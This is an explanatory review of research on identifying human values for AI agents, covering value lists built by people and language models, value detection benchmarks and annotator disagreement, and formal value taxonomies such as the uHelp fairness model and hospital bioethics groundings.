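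In the last task, workers assigned values to 100 opinions on each topic, with three workers per opinion and list. They used the context-specific values significantly more often than Schwartz's and agreed with each other significantly more. Only two of Schwartz's values reached even "fair" agreement on the usual scale, whereas many context-specific values did and a few reached "substantial" agreement. List length can't explain these differences for Covid-19, where the context-specific lists had 11 and 9 values and Schwartz's has 10. However, the comparison favours the context-specific lists because they were derived from the same collection of opinions.

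However, agreement was low for every list, partly because the task was difficult for untrained workers, according to the researchers. If people can't agree on which value an opinion expresses, any estimate of a citizen's priorities based on such labels will be uncertain.

These results only partly support the researchers' conjecture that context-specific values are more informative for decision makers and easier for laypeople to choose between. The ratings support the claim about informativeness. But nobody in the study had to choose between two values, and the clarity ratings for energy suggest that some residents could find the choice harder.

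### Did the two groups find the same values?

To see how much the results depended on who applied the method, Liscio and colleagues compared the two groups' lists using the opinions that workers had assigned to each value. For any two values, they divided the number of opinions assigned to both by the number assigned to at least one. If 10 opinions are assigned to economic prosperity and 8 to economic security, including 6 assigned to both, the overlap is 6 out of 12, or 0.5.

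Every value in one group's list overlapped with at least one value in the other's. The researchers conclude that the lists are consistent though not identical, and that no value is conceptually exclusive to one list.

That conclusion seems too strong. An overlap above zero requires only one shared opinion, and Schwartz's list nearly passes the same test. Each of his values overlapped with at least one value in each of the four lists, except conformity, which had no match in the second group's energy list. The 2022 evaluation acknowledges that this part of the analysis was qualitative and needs better experiments.

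The names are more informative. Some pairs are close, such as landscape preservation and "nature and landscape", and the second group's fairness corresponds to equal opportunities and regional benefits in the first group's list. But only the first group named energy independence. A program built on the second group's list would have no direct question for residents about it, even though the researchers give it as an example of what a policymaker should want to know.

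The groups were also very similar, since all the annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. Groups of pensioners or farmers might have produced quite different lists from the same opinions. It is also unclear how much the software contributed, because the researchers did not compare Axies with a version in which people read opinions in random order and merge values without help.

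Citizens had no direct say in the lists. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, which shares several authors with the Axies study, criticises the method for involving them only passively, with a few experts interpreting what citizens wrote. It calls for a representative set of stakeholders to take an active part and for updates to the list over time.

### Workshops and crowds

Value-sensitive design, an approach to developing technology, gives the people affected a more active role in identifying values. Designers talk to them, watch how they use a product or discuss scenarios with them. In one study of a home energy management system, researchers visited users and observed their daily lives. These methods usually involve few people because they need a human moderator.

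*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes how an advisory board of seven internal experts chose values for language models used by Amsterdam's city government. They rated ten predefined criteria from 1 to 5, and six of the seven gave inclusion the maximum score. They then wrote down what each value meant concretely. For inclusion, they expected a model to respond consistently whatever the user's gender, religion or origin.

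A developer can turn that definition into a test far more easily than a name with a few keywords. But the board consisted of city staff instead of residents, and a list of predefined criteria can lead people to overlook anything its writers did not think of. The project also surveyed chatbot users, which partly makes up for the lack of residents on the board.

Researchers can collect value words from large numbers of people, and psychologists have long done this with dictionaries. According to *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), psychologists compile words that describe values, remove synonyms and rare terms, ask people to rate themselves or others on the rest, and use statistics to find the dimensions behind the ratings. This takes a lot of manual work, and the resulting list can't adapt to a specific context.

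*Building and Validating Hierarchical Lexicons with a Case Study on Personal Values* (Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea, 2018) organises words for values into a tree. The 376 words and phrases came mainly from people in Kenya, the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, India and the United States, many of whom had named their three most important values. Software grouped the words by similarity, and online workers then rearranged them in a way that made more sense to them. Users of the tree can measure a broad value, such as "relationships", or only a more specific one within it, such as "family".

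The workers often disagreed about the best arrangement. On average, 53% of them chose the winning version of a branch, and 11% of decisions needed a tie-break. In one tie, three workers grouped family words roughly by gender and three separated romantic partners from "daughter". Both groupings are sensible, so the final tree partly reflects chance.

*Predicting Human Activities from User-Generated Content* (2019) used the tree's 50 value categories to score social media profiles. The tree has two weaknesses as a source of values for an agent. Some of its categories, such as animals, art and siblings, are things people care about rather than standards for judging actions. Some labels also fit poorly. When judges had to say which of two texts better expressed "respect", they picked the one with the higher score for that category only 11% of the time, compared with 100% for religion.

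The crowd-built tree also differs from Axies in that it lists general values rather than values for one setting. It draws on a far more varied group of people, but they named values without having a decision to make.

### Lists made by language models

A language model can read all 59,461 Covid-19 opinions, so there is no longer a need to show people a carefully chosen sample. Several research groups have therefore let models propose the values as well as sort them.

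In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A Claude model then labelled each value expressed in the assistant's responses with one to four words. To protect users' privacy, no human read these conversations.

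The result was 3,307 different values. Software converted their names into vectors and grouped them by similarity. A language model named the groups, and the process repeated until it produced 266 narrow groups, 26 broader ones and five top-level categories. Practical values made up 31% of the values expressed, epistemic values (concerning knowledge) 22%, social values 21%, protective values 14% and personal values 11%.

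The narrower levels of the hierarchy show how values depend on context. Autonomy appears as patient autonomy in healthcare, learner autonomy in education and team autonomy at work. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. An agent designer working in one of these areas could use the relevant branch as a first draft of the values that matter there.

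A list drawn from the 3,307 entries would only be a draft, because the entries describe what an AI assistant expresses in its answers, not what people want from it. The researchers count any normative consideration that appears to shape a response, so the most common entries include helpfulness, clarity and thoroughness. They also compiled a list of 2,483 values that users stated explicitly, but over half of the conversations contained none. Using Claude to analyse Claude's responses may also make values such as helpfulness more likely to turn up.

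The researchers decided in advance that there would be five top-level categories, so the categories partly reflect that choice. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) regrouped the same 266 narrow groups into four clusters, a number also set in advance, according to how values generalise in another language model. These clusters were attunement (to users' relationships and emotions), rigour, stewardship and integrity, and they only partly resemble the original categories. Designers should probably treat the top of such a tree as a convenient way of presenting it.

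*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same procedure to 5,728 dilemmas posted in four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each of the two options in a dilemma. For someone torn between moving to a city and staying in a small town, for example, the values were fulfilment and stability. The model produced 2,288 values, which the researchers grouped under four headings: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

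This data is closer to what Axies uses, because the values come from people's own choices and reasons. But allowing only one value per option is a significant simplification, since someone may stay in a small town for their parents' sake as well as for stability.

### Comparisons with human judgement

Both teams had people check the models' work. At Anthropic, six reviewers examined 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and accepted the extracted values in 98.8% of cases. In the Reddit study, two of its authors reviewed 800 values and both accepted 92% of them. They also sorted 458 values into the four headings by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic sorting matched their choice 96.7% of the time.

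These checks show that the models' answers are plausible, but not that people would have produced the same list. Anthropic's reviewers thought about which values they would have named, but they judged the model's answers instead of writing their own, and the researchers did not measure agreement between reviewers. In the Reddit study, the two researchers chose from four existing headings. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) goes a little further. Software reduced the values in explanations by people and models to a smaller set of clusters. Four of five annotators then proposed the same final taxonomy of 60 values, but they too started from values that software had extracted.

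Approval is also a weak test because language models write well. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators compared labels for interview passages without knowing who had written them, and preferred the model's labels to the human's 61% of the time. The researchers suspect polished wording may have been the reason.

A stricter test is to have people and a model create categories separately from the same texts. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* with 903 answers from a survey of PhD students. The topics were practical matters such as funding and well-being, not values. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groupings, GPT-5.4 and the human coders reached 0.61 for specific categories and 0.54 for broader themes. Agreement on the specific categories ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 across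 individual questions.

It's hard to say whether 0.61 is good, because only one person coded each question. The researchers compare it with 0.68 for humans, but that figure measures how well each coder's specific categories matched the same coder's themes. Two people separately coding the same question might have scored above or below 0.61.

Models may also divide the material less finely than people do. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that a language model produced fewer and much larger themes than human analysts. This could be a serious fault in a list of values. If a model grouped landscape preservation under sustainability, the list would hide the main conflict over wind turbines, which serve sustainability but harm the landscape.

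The categories identified also depend on which model creates them. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same interviews from an organisation and asked each to create categories for six topics. The average number of categories per topic ranged from 15 for one model to 25 for another. When a model applied its own categories to the same material three times, it was fairly consistent, with agreement between 0.76 and 0.92. A model can therefore apply its categories consistently even if they lack distinctions another model would have made. Agreement was lower, at about 0.69, when different models applied the same categories.

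Applying a finished list of values is probably easier than drawing one up. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the original instructions for classifying a set of texts, agreed with the human coders about as much as those coders agreed with each other (0.44 and 0.45). There is no comparable result for drawing up a list, because none of the value studies had people build their own from the same texts to compare with the model's. A good first test would use the Súdwest-Fryslân opinions, for which two human lists already exist, and check whether a model names energy independence.

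## How well can software recognise values in text?

Given a list of values, an agent can look for them in what people write. For example, a program that supports an energy consultation could label each comment with the values it expresses and use the labels to estimate what residents care about. Liscio and Murukannaiah's *Context-Specific Values in Natural Language* points out that value surveys are expensive and difficult to answer, whereas text lets people express their values naturally.

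In value detection, designers set the list of values in advance, and the program decides which of them, if any, apply to each sentence or comment.

### Dictionaries, classifiers and prompts

The oldest method uses a value dictionary, which lists words for each value. If a resident writes "I want my children to be safe when they cycle past the site", the program finds "safe" and counts one mention of security. It would also wrongly count "It's safe to say that nobody asked us", and it would miss the concern for security in "What if a blade comes off near the school?"

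*Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers moved from writing dictionaries by hand to using software to expand them from a few starting words. Some programs compare the meanings of words instead of counting exact matches. Adapting a dictionary to a new topic still takes a lot of work because someone has to add relevant words and remove irrelevant ones.

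A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled with values. It usually starts from a language model such as BERT or DeBERTa, gives each value a probability, and assigns every value whose probability is above a threshold. In one test sentence, a minister argued that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. A classifier given only this sentence labelled it as caring, a form of benevolence. A version that was also given the rest of the article and two short notes about values labelled it as the security of society, as the human annotators had.

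The newest method is to prompt a large language model. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which defines each value in one line and asks which values a sentence relates to. For "The village should decide where the turbines go", a model might return "self-direction: action". This requires no training, so a designer can switch to a context-specific list by replacing the definitions.

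Researchers score all three methods by precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct), recall (the share of correct labels that the program finds) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are. Macro-F1 weights every label equally, while micro-F1 gives more weight to common labels, so the two scores can differ widely. In a collection of tweets about hate speech that Liscio and colleagues used, a program that labels every tweet "nonmoral" has a micro-F1 of 92% and a macro-F1 of 9%.

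Macro-F1 can be calculated in different ways. Liscio and colleagues average the F1 scores of the individual values, but the official script for one widely used dataset first averages precision and recall across values and then calculates F1 from those averages, as *MoVa* (2025) explains. If a program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 for one value, and the reverse for another, the first method gives 0.18 and the second gives 0.5.

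### The ValueEval datasets

Much of the recent work uses data from ValueEval, a series of competitions for programs that detect values. The 2023 competition used short arguments, each with a conclusion and a premise for or against it. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes the 9,324 arguments, whose sources range from an Indian discussion website to Islamic religious texts. For each new argument, three online workers answered a yes-or-no question about each of 54 values.

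The researchers grouped these values into 20 categories: Schwartz's 19 refined values and "universalism: objectivity". The extra category seems to partly fill the gap for truth and knowledge in his list. The workers' agreement on the new arguments was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Software merged their answers into a single set of labels, and an expert reviewed 727 arguments on which the workers had disagreed. A combination of several trained classifiers won the competition.

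In 2024, the organisers switched to sentences from news articles and political manifestos. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports 74,231 sentences in nine languages, labelled by more than 70 value scholars. Before the scholars resolved their differences, agreement was 0.546 overall, ranging from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek. The Hebrew team found values in 86% of sentences and the French team in only 30%. The texts may differ that much, or the teams may have had different ideas of how clearly a sentence must express a value to count.

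About half of the sentences express no value, and some values are very rare. The security of society appears in 8.6% of sentences and humility in 0.2%, so a classifier has few examples of humility to learn from. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) adds that the signs of a value are often subtle, especially in technocratic or institutional language, and may become clear only from the surrounding text.

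### Results from 2026

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested whether programs recognise values in the 2024 data better when they see more of the document or receive notes that define values or explain how they differ. The table gives macro-F1 for a classifier trained on this data and for three language models that had seen no labelled examples.

| Program | Sentence | Sentence and notes | Document | Document and notes |
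|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base (trained) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

The classifier did best with all the available input, whereas the language models did worse when given the whole document. Notes helped all four programs, apparently for different reasons. When Yeste and Rosso replaced the relevant notes with random ones, the classifier kept most of its improvement, but Gemma lost most or all of it.

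Notes can also introduce errors. In the article with the minister's argument, a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals must be handled better. The classifier at first correctly labelled this as conformity to rules, but when given notes on the security of society, it added that value too, confusing the topic of the article with a value in the sentence.

The language models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and Yeste and Rosso consider their scores a lower bound. Labelled examples in the prompt might have helped, and the strongest models of late 2026 might well do better. But no version of any program reached an F1 of 0.18 for humility, independent thought or avoiding upsetting others.

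A similar classifier in Yeste and Rosso (2026), *Beyond Independent Labels*, had a macro-F1 of 0.293 and a micro-F1 of 0.343. The micro-F1 and the number of labels it assigned imply that about three in ten of those labels were correct, and that it found about four in ten of the labels it should have.

The same study tested whether Schwartz's circle could improve the classifier. An extra step made the program more likely to assign neighbouring values together and less likely to combine opposite ones. For a sentence about dominance, it removed two incorrect labels, dependability and concern for others, which lie on the other side of the circle. Across all the sentences, the labels fitted the circle slightly better, but macro-F1 rose only to 0.294. The circle may not help much with single sentences because they usually express one value at most.

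### When readers disagree

These scores treat the annotators' final labels as correct. Epstein and colleagues questioned whether a single correct label exists. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and obtained ratings for 5,211 of them. After completing training and a short test, each rater scored 30 posts on how strongly they expressed each of the 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6.

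One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from looking at people, while others saw little or no humility in it.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing how two people ranked the 19 values for the same post. The average rank correlation was only 0.201, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This measure understates agreement on posts that express few values. If two raters each mark a single value and choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that 17 values are absent. If both mark nothing, the pair drops out of the calculation despite agreeing perfectly. The figure is therefore more useful for comparisons than as an absolute measure of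 agreement.

| Compared with an individual rater | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The trained GPT-4o agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't mean that it understands values better than people do. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a program that predicts the average will usually be closer to a given person than another person is.

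Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement between raters, but not all of it. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict how strongly they saw it in posts. Adjusting the model to each person, using their answers to 25 extra questions, improved its result from 0.294 to 0.334, which would be hard to explain if people differed only at random. Most of the variation is unexplained, so it is unclear how much reflects real differences in interpretation.

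A majority vote hides these differences. If four of six readers see humility in a post, the dataset records humility, and a program that gives the other two readers' answer is marked wrong. Designers could instead store the share of readers who chose each label, or predict how a particular reader would label the text. If an agent is meant to identify what a writer cares about, though, the writer's own interpretation is probably the most important, and the readers in this study were judging other people's posts.

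### Moving to a new topic

A classifier can also fail because people express the same value in different words. Liscio and colleagues give the example of safety, which involves seat belts and speed limits in discussions of driving but face masks and social distancing in a pandemic. People's attitude to a value can change as well. Liscio and Murukannaiah compared what classifiers had learned about subversion from two sets of tweets. The words associated with it included "mayhem" and "overthrow" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "defiance" and "encourage" in the Black Lives Matter tweets.

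To measure the effect, Liscio and colleagues used 35,108 tweets on seven topics, such as the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. The tweets had labels from Moral Foundations Theory, with separate labels for each virtue and its opposite, such as care and harm. They trained BERT on different combinations of topics, setting aside each of the seven topics in turn, and averaged the results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
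|---|---|---|
| Six topics | The same six | 66.1% |
| Six topics | The seventh | 45.1% |
| The seventh topic only | The seventh | 46.7% |
| The seventh topic only | The other six | 30.7% |
| Six topics, then the seventh | The seventh | 54.2% |
| Six topics, then the seventh | The original six | 54.9% |

The drop from 66.1% to 45.1% exaggerates the problem, because some topics are difficult even for a classifier trained on them. A fairer comparison is between the scores on the seventh topic without training on it (45.1%) and with training on it (54.2%). The loss varied by topic. For Hurricane Sandy, macro-F1 was 38.6% without hurricane tweets in training and 55.6% with them.

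A classifier trained on one topic performed poorly on the others. The most common error was labelling a tweet nonmoral when it expressed a value, which would make an agent underestimate how much people care. Training the classifier on a new topic also reduced its macro-F1 on the original six from 66.1% to 54.9%. An agent that moves between settings may therefore need a separate classifier for each.

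Adapting a classifier doesn't require many new labels. After training on six topics, BERT needed only a tenth of the tweets on the seventh, roughly 500, to match a version trained solely on 90% of the seventh topic's tweets. *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (2022) reports that another adaptation method improved results by up to 12.1% on new social movements and up to 5.26% on data about COVID-19 vaccines. It is unclear how well the 2026 classifiers would transfer, because Yeste and Rosso trained and tested them on the same collection of texts.

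When BERT had trained only on the test topic, at least one annotator agreed with it in 80% of its errors. This fell to 60% when it had trained on the other six topics instead. Disagreement among annotators therefore explains a smaller share of its errors on unfamiliar topics.

### From labels to a person's priorities

Even a correct label shows only that a text refers to a value. A journalist who reports a minister's appeal to security doesn't necessarily care about security. The 2024 ValueEval data records whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, but this describes the situation, not the writer's attitude. "Burglaries have doubled" presents security as constrained, whether the writer is a worried resident or a statistician. Some datasets that *MoVa* uses come closer to capturing attitudes by recording whether a response supports a value, contradicts it or doesn't refer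 to it.

Knowing that someone holds a value doesn't show how they rank it against others. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2023 project by van der Meer and colleagues that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Users with more dissimilar profiles tended to disagree more, so the profiles contain some information. But how often people mention a value also depends on the subject. A consultation about wind turbines will produce many comments about the landscape, including from people who would accept the turbines for a small discount on their bills. To rank the landscape against lower bills, an agent needs evidence of what people choose when they can't have both.

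Label errors can cause a program to rank a person's values in the wrong order. Suppose a resident writes ten sentences that express tolerance and eight that express security. If the program finds 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, it will count about three for tolerance and five for security, which reverses their order. Collecting more comments from the same resident or averaging over many residents won't correct this, because the program consistently misses tolerance more often than security.

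When a value is rare, even a low error rate can make most of its labels wrong. In 10,000 sentences like those in the 2024 data, about 20 express humility. A program that finds all 20 but also wrongly labels 1% of the others will produce about 100 false labels, so five out of six people it describes as humble could be mislabelled.

Designers can hand-label a sample of comments from the agent's own setting, measure the program's errors for each value, and use them to correct the totals for the whole group. This correction doesn't show which residents' values the program has got wrong. Yeste and Rosso advise against using the labels to profile individuals. If an agent has to advise a particular person, it could show them the sentences behind its estimate and ask whether the estimate is right.

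## How is a value word tied to facts a program can check?

Software that can identify fairness as a value in a resident's comment still can't tell whether a situation is fair. To do that, it needs a grounding, which links the word to facts it can check. Osman and d'Inverno have proposed one of the most detailed models for writing groundings down. They represent each value as a taxonomy that starts with an abstract word and branches into more specific meanings until it reaches conditions a program can test.

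### The value taxonomy

A value taxonomy V = (N, E, I) consists of nodes N, edges E and an importance function I. A node is either a label node, which holds a name such as "fairness", or a property node, which holds a condition that a program can check in a given state. Each edge points from a more general node (the parent) to a more specific one (its child). The importance function gives a node a number or leaves its importance undefined.

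In the taxonomy for the uHelp app, fairness has two children, reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity leads to "balanced give and take", which has two property nodes. One compares a member's requests with their offers of help, and the other compares requests with the number of times others chose the member to help. Fair treatment leads to "balanced division of labour", whose property node compares the volunteers' workloads. It also leads to "fair reward", which means that demanding tasks deserve more credit. Nobody has written a condition for fair reward, so it is only a label and the program can't take it into account.

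The nodes and edges form a directed acyclic graph, which means following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. This is also true of a tree, but a tree allows each node only one parent. Osman and d'Inverno need to allow more than one because "equal treatment", for example, belongs under both social justice and equality.

Property nodes can't have children. For example, a comparison of two counts is more specific than reciprocity, so it would make little sense as the parent of reciprocity. A property could in principle be the parent of a narrower property, but software would then have to verify that the parent covers the child. Osman and d'Inverno leave that possibility to future work.

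Designers can write the conditions in whatever formal language suits them. The uHelp conditions only compare numbers, but a designer could also use deontic logic, which deals with permissions and prohibitions.

Every taxonomy belongs to a person or a group. The model also distinguishes a neighbour's own taxonomy from an agent's belief about it. An agent that has misjudged the neighbour can then correct that belief without changing its own values.

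### The averaging rule

Stakeholders find it hard to rate the importance of every node, so the model includes a rule for working out the missing numbers. It requires a parent's importance to be an average of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno derive this from three requirements. The order of the children must not matter, a parent whose children all have the same importance must have that importance too, and raising a child's importance must never lower the parent's. Several kinds of average meet these requirements. They choose the ordinary mean, where c₁ to cₖ are the children of node n:

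I(n) = (I(c₁) + … + I(cₖ)) / k

Importance ranges from −1 to 1, and negative numbers mean opposition to a value. If a parent node has an importance of 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other child must have 0.4. If people have rated all the nodes and the ratings are inconsistent, the software reports an error and stops.

The rule can produce numbers outside the permitted range. If stakeholders give a parent 0.9 and one of its two children 0.2, the published procedure gives the other child 1.6. The rule can also copy a number from one node to another. If a group rates only the even division of work, fair reward receives the same importance, although nobody has rated it and no program can check it.

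Averaging may also be wrong to always make a parent less important than its most important child. Suppose a group rates an even workload at 0.9 and later adds a minor condition, such as thanking volunteers promptly, at 0.1. The importance of fairness falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though nobody in the group cares less about fairness. The effect may be limited, because Osman and d'Inverno's overall alignment score uses only the importances of the property nodes. The rule also assumes that importances can be meaningfully averaged, which some might dispute.

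### One taxonomy for two communities

A context-based taxonomy has the same nodes and edges as the general one but its own importances. At first, uHelp's taxonomy contained only the branch for reciprocity, which reflected what the single mothers meant by fairness. The developers added the branch for the division of labour when they talked to the group that supports older people. That group could then switch off the conditions it didn't want by setting their importance to zero.

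| Condition | Older people's group | Single mothers, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests are in proportion to offers of help | 0 | 0.8 |
| Requests are in proportion to times chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers have similar workloads | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The two views of fairness came from real discussions, but the numbers are illustrative. In the example, the single mothers see the new condition about workloads, like it, and add it to their own version, which they could not have done if the second group had started from scratch. Software can keep a growing taxonomy readable by hiding every branch that leads only to zeros, so the older people's group sees a single path from fairness to an even workload.

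Setting a condition to zero means the group is indifferent to it. That may be too weak here, because balanced give and take went against this group's values. A negative number would express opposition, so behaviour that satisfies the condition would count as less fair by the group's standards.

The zeros also cause a problem for the averaging rule. In the older people's taxonomy, reciprocity has an importance of 0 and fair treatment has 0.9, so fairness should average 0.45. Osman and d'Inverno instead let the nodes above the workload condition inherit its 0.9. That would be correct if the software removed the unwanted branches before averaging, but the published procedure averages first and hides branches afterwards. A developer who implements the model has to decide which version is right.

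A context can be a set of checkable conditions, and it applies when all of them are true. For instance, the app could use a group's registered purpose to select the right taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno mention this idea without developing it.

### A condition that rewards taking

Osman and d'Inverno describe the single mothers' idea of fairness as not asking for help more often than one offers it, but the condition they print for the property node is:

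requests / offers > 1

A member meets this condition only by asking for help more often than offering it, which is the opposite of the stated meaning. The formula for the satisfaction degree, the number that shows how far a member's behaviour fulfils the condition, has the same problem. In this formula, R is the ratio of requests to offers and max R is the highest ratio the designers allow for:

satisfaction = (R − 1) / (max R − 1) if R > 1, and R − 1 otherwise

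The table applies both to four hypothetical members, with max R set to 10.

| Requests | Offers | Fair as described? | Meets the printed condition? | Printed satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Yes | No | −0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | No | Yes | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1 | No | Yes | 1 |

The condition based on how often others chose a member to help is also reversed, although Osman and d'Inverno explain in their longer paper that satisfaction rises with the ratio. The February 2026 version of the shorter paper still contains both formulas. Their example of a community with incentives to volunteer makes the intended direction clear, because they give it a satisfaction of 0.5 for this condition. Under the printed formula, every extra offer of help would lower the score.

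An app that followed the formula would restrict its most generous members and favour the greedy ones the single mothers wanted to avoid. It couldn't score the worst case, a member who asks for help and never offers it, because that member has zero offers and the program can't divide by zero. If the developers fixed this by using the maximum ratio instead, that member would get a perfect score.

The definition of a taxonomy doesn't rule out this mistake. The condition is at the end of a path, software can verify it, and the importances can still average correctly. Only someone who knows what the community means by fairness can notice that the formula means something else. Most members of a mutual-aid group won't want to read formulas, but they can judge examples. If the developers had shown the single mothers the table above, someone would probably have objected at once.

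The community also has to decide how to correct the formula. The simplest repair is to reverse the sign of every score. The first member in the table would then get 0.75 and the last −1, but the member with five requests and five offers would still get 0. The highest score would go to people who never ask for anything. This suits a group worried only about greedy members. A group that takes "balance" literally would want a ratio of 1 to score highest, perhaps because people find it easier to ask for help when everyone does.

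The condition for an even workload correctly requires the difference between the actual distribution of tasks and a perfectly equal one to be below a threshold, ε. One measure Osman and d'Inverno suggest is the earth mover's distance, which here can be the share of tasks that would have to be reassigned to make the workloads equal. Suppose three volunteers have completed twelve tasks and ε is 0.25. If they did 5, 4 and 3 tasks, one of the twelve would have to be reassigned, so the difference is 0.08 and the condition holds. If they did 8, 2 and 2, the difference is 0.33 and the condition fails.

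Satisfaction falls from 1 for equal workloads to 0 at the threshold, and reaches −1 for the most unequal distribution possible. Whoever chooses ε decides how much inequality counts as fair. The condition also counts an hour of heavy cleaning and a five-minute phone call as one task each, which volunteers may well dispute.

### Outcomes and duties in a hospital

The uHelp conditions apply to totals that build up over time, but other values need conditions on a single action. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues use both kinds of grounding for the four principles of medical ethics at Hospital del Mar. They judge beneficence and non-maleficence by consequences, so the program compares the patient's condition before and after treatment. They treat autonomy and justice as duties, which an action can violate even if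 it turns out well.

Researchers working with three hospital doctors identified 13 criteria for describing a patient's condition, including frailty, discomfort, emotional distress and the ability to manage daily activities. In the simplest formula they suggest, a program scores a treatment by subtracting each criterion's value after the treatment from its value before, then adding up the differences. If discomfort falls from 3 to 1, the treatment gains 2 points.

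The direction of each scale also matters. The hospital measures independence in daily activities on a scale where 100% is the best result, so the same subtraction would count a drop from 100% to 60% as an improvement. The researchers point out that designers have to set the range of each criterion to suit the formula, but a designer who forgot to do so for one of the 13 might not notice.

For autonomy, the doctors agreed on three norms. Staff must tell patients what will happen with and without a treatment, unless the patients prefer not to know. Staff must also respect patients' wishes about treatment, and they must not coerce or persuade patients to accept or refuse it. The medical team enters a 1 for each norm that staff respected and a 0 for each one they did not, because the evidence is in consent forms and conversations that the program can't check.

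One suggestion is to combine the three answers in a weighted sum. With equal weights, an action that violates one norm would still score two out of three. This fits poorly with the researchers' own description of autonomy, in which some actions are unacceptable under any circumstances. Requiring an action to satisfy all three norms would fit that description better.

The planned variables for autonomy also differ from the norms. They record whether the patient understood the instructions, whether staff explained the possible treatments, and whether the patient decided without pressure. None records whether staff then did what the patient wanted. If a patient in severe pain refused a sedative after a full explanation and staff gave it anyway, they could still truthfully enter 1 for all three variables. A separate criterion records whether the patient has left instructions about treatment,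 but not whether anyone followed them.

The researchers found no clear norms for justice. To judge whether a treatment is just, a program would have to compare it with what similar patients received, and a single patient's record doesn't contain that information.

The discussions with the three doctors took several months. They produced the general form of the formulas for beneficence and non-maleficence, but not the exact functions, and they reflected only three people's views. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore designed a study in which ten doctors and nurses judge 150 synthetic cases generated from real ones. Three participants assess each case and mark which principles the action promotes or demotes. Software then looks for a short arithmetic formula that reproduces their answers.

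Judging a case is easier than writing a formula, and other hospitals could repeat the study to see whether their staff understand the principles differently. But the formula can use only the recorded variables, so it can't capture a consideration that nobody included. To reduce this risk, the researchers first ask five professionals to review 75 real cases and name the criteria that matter, with room for open answers. The researchers don't show the diagnosis when participants assess the principles, because they and the doctors expect it to make no difference, so the formula will miss any effect it does have.

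*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two types of formula with one function, align(s, a, s′, v). The function takes the patient's state, the action, the next state and a value, and returns a number from −1 (demoted) to 1 (promoted). Because it receives both the action and its result, it can represent duties as well as consequences. The paper gives no figures for how well the function matches clinicians' judgements and leaves tests on the hospital's protocols to future work.

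VALAWAI, an EU-funded project that supports this research, plans to show such judgements to doctors. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* describes a tool that would complement the hospital's existing system for choosing the intensity of a patient's treatment, and would show staff which values an action promotes or demotes. VALAWAI's *Patient treatment UI* presents an interface that simulates this feedback. The hospital project has shown that doctors can help choose criteria and norms, but no published evidence yet shows that the resulting scores agree with doctors' judgement or improve care.

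### Grounding functions

A taxonomy breaks a value down into named conditions. A grounding function skips the names and assigns scores directly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of entities E, which can be options, outcomes or sequences of actions. For each value v, an alignment function A_v gives every entity a number, and a higher number means that the entity promotes the value more. The grounding function puts these numbers into a list:

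G(e) = (A_v₁(e), …, A_vₘ(e))

One example is a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability and can take one of two routes. Efficiency is defined as minus the travel time and sustainability as minus the fuel consumption, so using less time or fuel gives a higher score.

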